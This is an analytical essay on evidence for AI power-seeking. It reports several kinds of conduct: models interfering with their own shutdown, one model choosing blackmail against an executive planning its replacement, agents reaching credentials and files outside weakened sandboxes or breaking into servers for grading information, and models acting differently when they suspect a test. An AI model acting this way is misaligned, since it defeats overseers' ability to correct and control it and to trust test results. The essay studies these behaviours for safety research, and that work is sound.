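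Training can also create something like an evolved drive. In one experiment, an agent in a maze earned rewards by using keys to open chests. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so every key was useful. The researchers then reversed the proportions, and the agent still collected all the keys although it needed only half of them. It did this without rivals, ancestors or human text to copy. Collecting keys had always helped it earn rewards, and the habit outlasted its usefulness, much as the human taste for sugar has. The agent probably didn't reason that spare keys might be useful later.

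AI systems therefore lack evolved drives in the strict sense but may have substitutes for them, which changes the earlier arithmetic. In the worked example, the four comparisons were weaker evidence because AI lacked a feature that could explain power-seeking in all of them. Suppose that feature is evolved motives, and that AI picks them up from text well enough to seek power with probability 0.6, instead of 0.3, if they are the true explanation. The four comparisons then raise the probability that AI seeks power from 0.60 to 0.75, instead of from 0.55 to 0.68. Human history would be a better guide to AI, though for a reason that Omohundro and Bostrom didn't have in mind.

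### Models that interfere with their own shutdown

In 2025 the research group Palisade gave language models a series of easy mathematics problems to solve on a computer they could control. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Palisade had told the models to allow this. Three OpenAI models still interfered with the shutdown: codex-mini in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time. When Palisade left out the instruction to allow the shutdown, Anthropic's model interfered in 3 runs and Google's in 9.

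Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected the models were confused. The models had instructions to solve all the problems and to allow a shutdown that would make this impossible, with no indication of which mattered more. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both stopped interfering with it. If this explanation is right, the models had been trying to obey the instruction they took to be more important.

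Ambiguous instructions don't fully explain why models resist shutdown. Palisade later tested more models with a range of instructions, and some still interfered when explicitly told not to, in one case in 97 per cent of runs. The rate depended on the wording, and models were more likely to resist when told that they would never run again. Shutdown stops them from finishing the problems whether or not anyone restarts them later, so concern for the task can't account for this difference. It looks more like imitation of human fears, although a model might also have some longer-term goal that requires it to keep running.

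The ambiguity reading is also only partly reassuring, because a model that puts its task ahead of its own shutdown unless told that shutdown takes priority is doing what the instrumental argument describes. The results do suggest that the tendency is shallow, unlike Rockefeller's ambition, since one clear sentence removed it in some models.

Another way to separate imitation from means-end reasoning is to compare models that have read similar text but were trained differently afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Yufei He and colleagues compared models trained heavily in this way with models trained mainly to give answers that people like. When tasks gave the models opportunities to do things such as acquire resources or copy themselves, the first group did so about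 twice as often. This suggests that training on results is a cause, but the models also differed in other ways, and the study measured what they wrote, not what they did with real resources.

### What selects AI models

Reinforcement learning is a form of selection that acts on a model's behaviour before any customer sees it. It rewards finishing the task in a way that satisfies the grader, not owning resources as such. Suppose an agent finishes 60 per cent of its tasks by permitted means and 70 per cent when it also uses resources it isn't allowed to use. If the grader catches a share *d* of the attempts that break the rules and gives them no credit, breaking the rules scores 0.7 × (1 − *d*) on average. That is more than 0.6 when *d* is below one in seven, so a grader that catches a smaller share of violations than that trains the agent to commit them.

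The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information about their grading, as one would expect of agents trained to score well. This isn't proof that the training caused the behavior, since agents without it might also seek such information. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning after the incidents to improve safety. Evidently, companies under strong competitive pressure can give up some speed, at least for a time.

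After training, companies decide which models to release and customers decide which to pay for. Customers can keep a model running even if it does nothing to bring that about. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. GPT-4o hadn't planned this. Users defended it because they liked its manner, much as the travellers in Alchian's story kept going because they happened to choose the road with petrol. OpenAI still retired it from ChatGPT the following February.

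Acquiring money or computing power doesn't help a model in the same way. A model that takes over a server gets no successors unless it can copy itself there and keep running, or unless its developer trains the next model on what it did. The developer normally decides how many copies to run. Boudry and Friederich argued that this kind of selection is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild. A model caught taking things also hurts its developer's business. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction to the 2026 incidents as fierce, although the harm was fairly small.

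AI systems face competition, but at present it rewards them for being useful, being likeable and passing tests. It rewards taking resources only where that helps with one of these and goes unnoticed. This could change if agents began paying for their own computing from their earnings, because an agent that earned more could then run more copies of itself.

### How far training removes the behaviour

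Anthropic's tests of its own models give the clearest figures on how far makers control their AI systems. AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer system that limits the files and networks they can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1 per cent (Pogorelec 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

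Models get out of sandboxes more often than readers might infer from these figures. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and put something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models had. Because the scenarios were designed to be tempting, the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

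O'Rahilly and Kaviani reduced this behaviour by up to 96 per cent with simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. A 96 per cent reduction would bring a rate of one in three down to about one in 75. As with shutdown, part of the problem seems to be that nobody had clearly told the model its limits. A human contractor who hadn't been told the limits might also look in an unlocked storeroom for a missing part.

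AI does differ from the four sources in how much control its makers have, but the difference is less secure than the percentages imply. Anthropic's June tests rated Mythos 5 slightly behind one earlier Claude model, about level with another and ahead of the rest, and the incident in the British test came a month later. Pierucci and colleagues also cite work in which standard safety training failed to remove a model's existing deceptive behaviour and left a false impression of safety.

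Better behaviour also doesn't guarantee lower risk. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company considered the model the best-aligned it had released and also probably the most dangerous in this respect. It misbehaved less often but could do more damage when it did.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Eleven months later, Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (2026) raised its rating of catastrophic risk from very low to low because the incidents had made the company less certain.

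METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the case for the low rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The review came before Mythos 5.2, so it doesn't account for the 3.1 per cent.

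If METR is right, the models' record so far resembles that of the Dutch traders in Nagasaki, who behaved well where they were too weak to do otherwise. The record would then be weak evidence of how the same models would act if they were much more capable.

### Models that suspect a test

A low rate of misbehaviour is reassuring only if models behave the same way when they don't think anyone is testing them. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed models in a fictional company, where a model could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. Although the scenarios in the two groups may have differed in other ways, the gap is large enough to take seriously.

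Newer models are more likely to treat a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states to score transcripts of its behaviour in automated audits. They counted the transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The table shows their results beside the sandbox figures, which come from a different test.

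| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Suspicion of a test affected a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The published rate of 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 is compatible with very different rates of misbehaviour in the sandbox scenarios it did not recognize as tests. If it recognized 43 per cent of the scenarios as tests and never misbehaved in those, its rate in the others would be 3.1/0.57, or 5.4 per cent. If it recognized 90 per cent and again never misbehaved in those, its rate in the others would be 31 per cent, not far below Mythos 5's overall figure.

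But growing suspicion probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. If Mythos 5 was about as suspicious as Mythos 5.1, the share of scenarios unaffected by suspicion fell from 65 to 57 per cent. That alone would have cut the rate from 39 to about 34 per cent, far above 3.1. Opus 5.5 was less suspicious than Mythos 5.2 but did almost as well in the sandbox. This reasoning assumes that the audits caught most of the suspicion, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that there may be more than the company believes.

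Suspicion could also push the figures the other way. A model that thinks a set of passwords is fake may use them more freely than it would use real ones. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The company could learn more by making some scenarios more realistic and others less so, and comparing the results.

Other models have shown the same pattern. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6, but also talked about being tested significantly more often than previous models. Training might have made the model better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught them to do well on the published tests.

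### The weight of the analogies beside direct tests

Suppose researchers directly test the AI in the worked example, where the four sources might share a flaw. A strong test gives a result that is ten times as probable if it is right as if it is wrong, and a weak test gives one that is twice as probable. These numbers are again illustrative.

| Direct test | Probability without the four sources | Probability with them | Difference |
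|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Strong, finds power-seeking | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Strong, finds none | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Weak, finds none | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

A strong test of AI systems makes the analogies much less important, whatever the result, but a weak test barely changes their importance. A reassuring result is weak evidence if the model detected signs that it was being tested, so the analogies keep more weight than one would expect from the number of AI experiments.

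For the models people use now, direct tests are still much better evidence than comparisons with corporations, states, colonizers or evolved organisms. Mythos 5's 39 per cent, for example, was measured on the model itself. But the argument's conclusion is about more advanced systems, so using tests of today's models to support it also means comparing one kind of agent with another. This comparison is closer than the other four, since later systems may descend from current ones and share their training methods. However, Anthropic's Risk Report also lists sudden changes in capability or behaviour with scale as a limitation, and if those happen, a good record among weaker models could be a poor guide to stronger ones.

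Researchers also can't give a system a real opportunity to take over a country to see what it does. States and colonizers have had such opportunities, so their record is most useful for behavior that is hard to test directly. The record can also suggest tests. The Dutch East India Company, for example, treated weak opponents very differently from strong ones. Researchers could give the same model access to something useful under a strong guard and under a weak one, with the same rules in both cases, and see whether it breaks the rules more often when the guard is weak.
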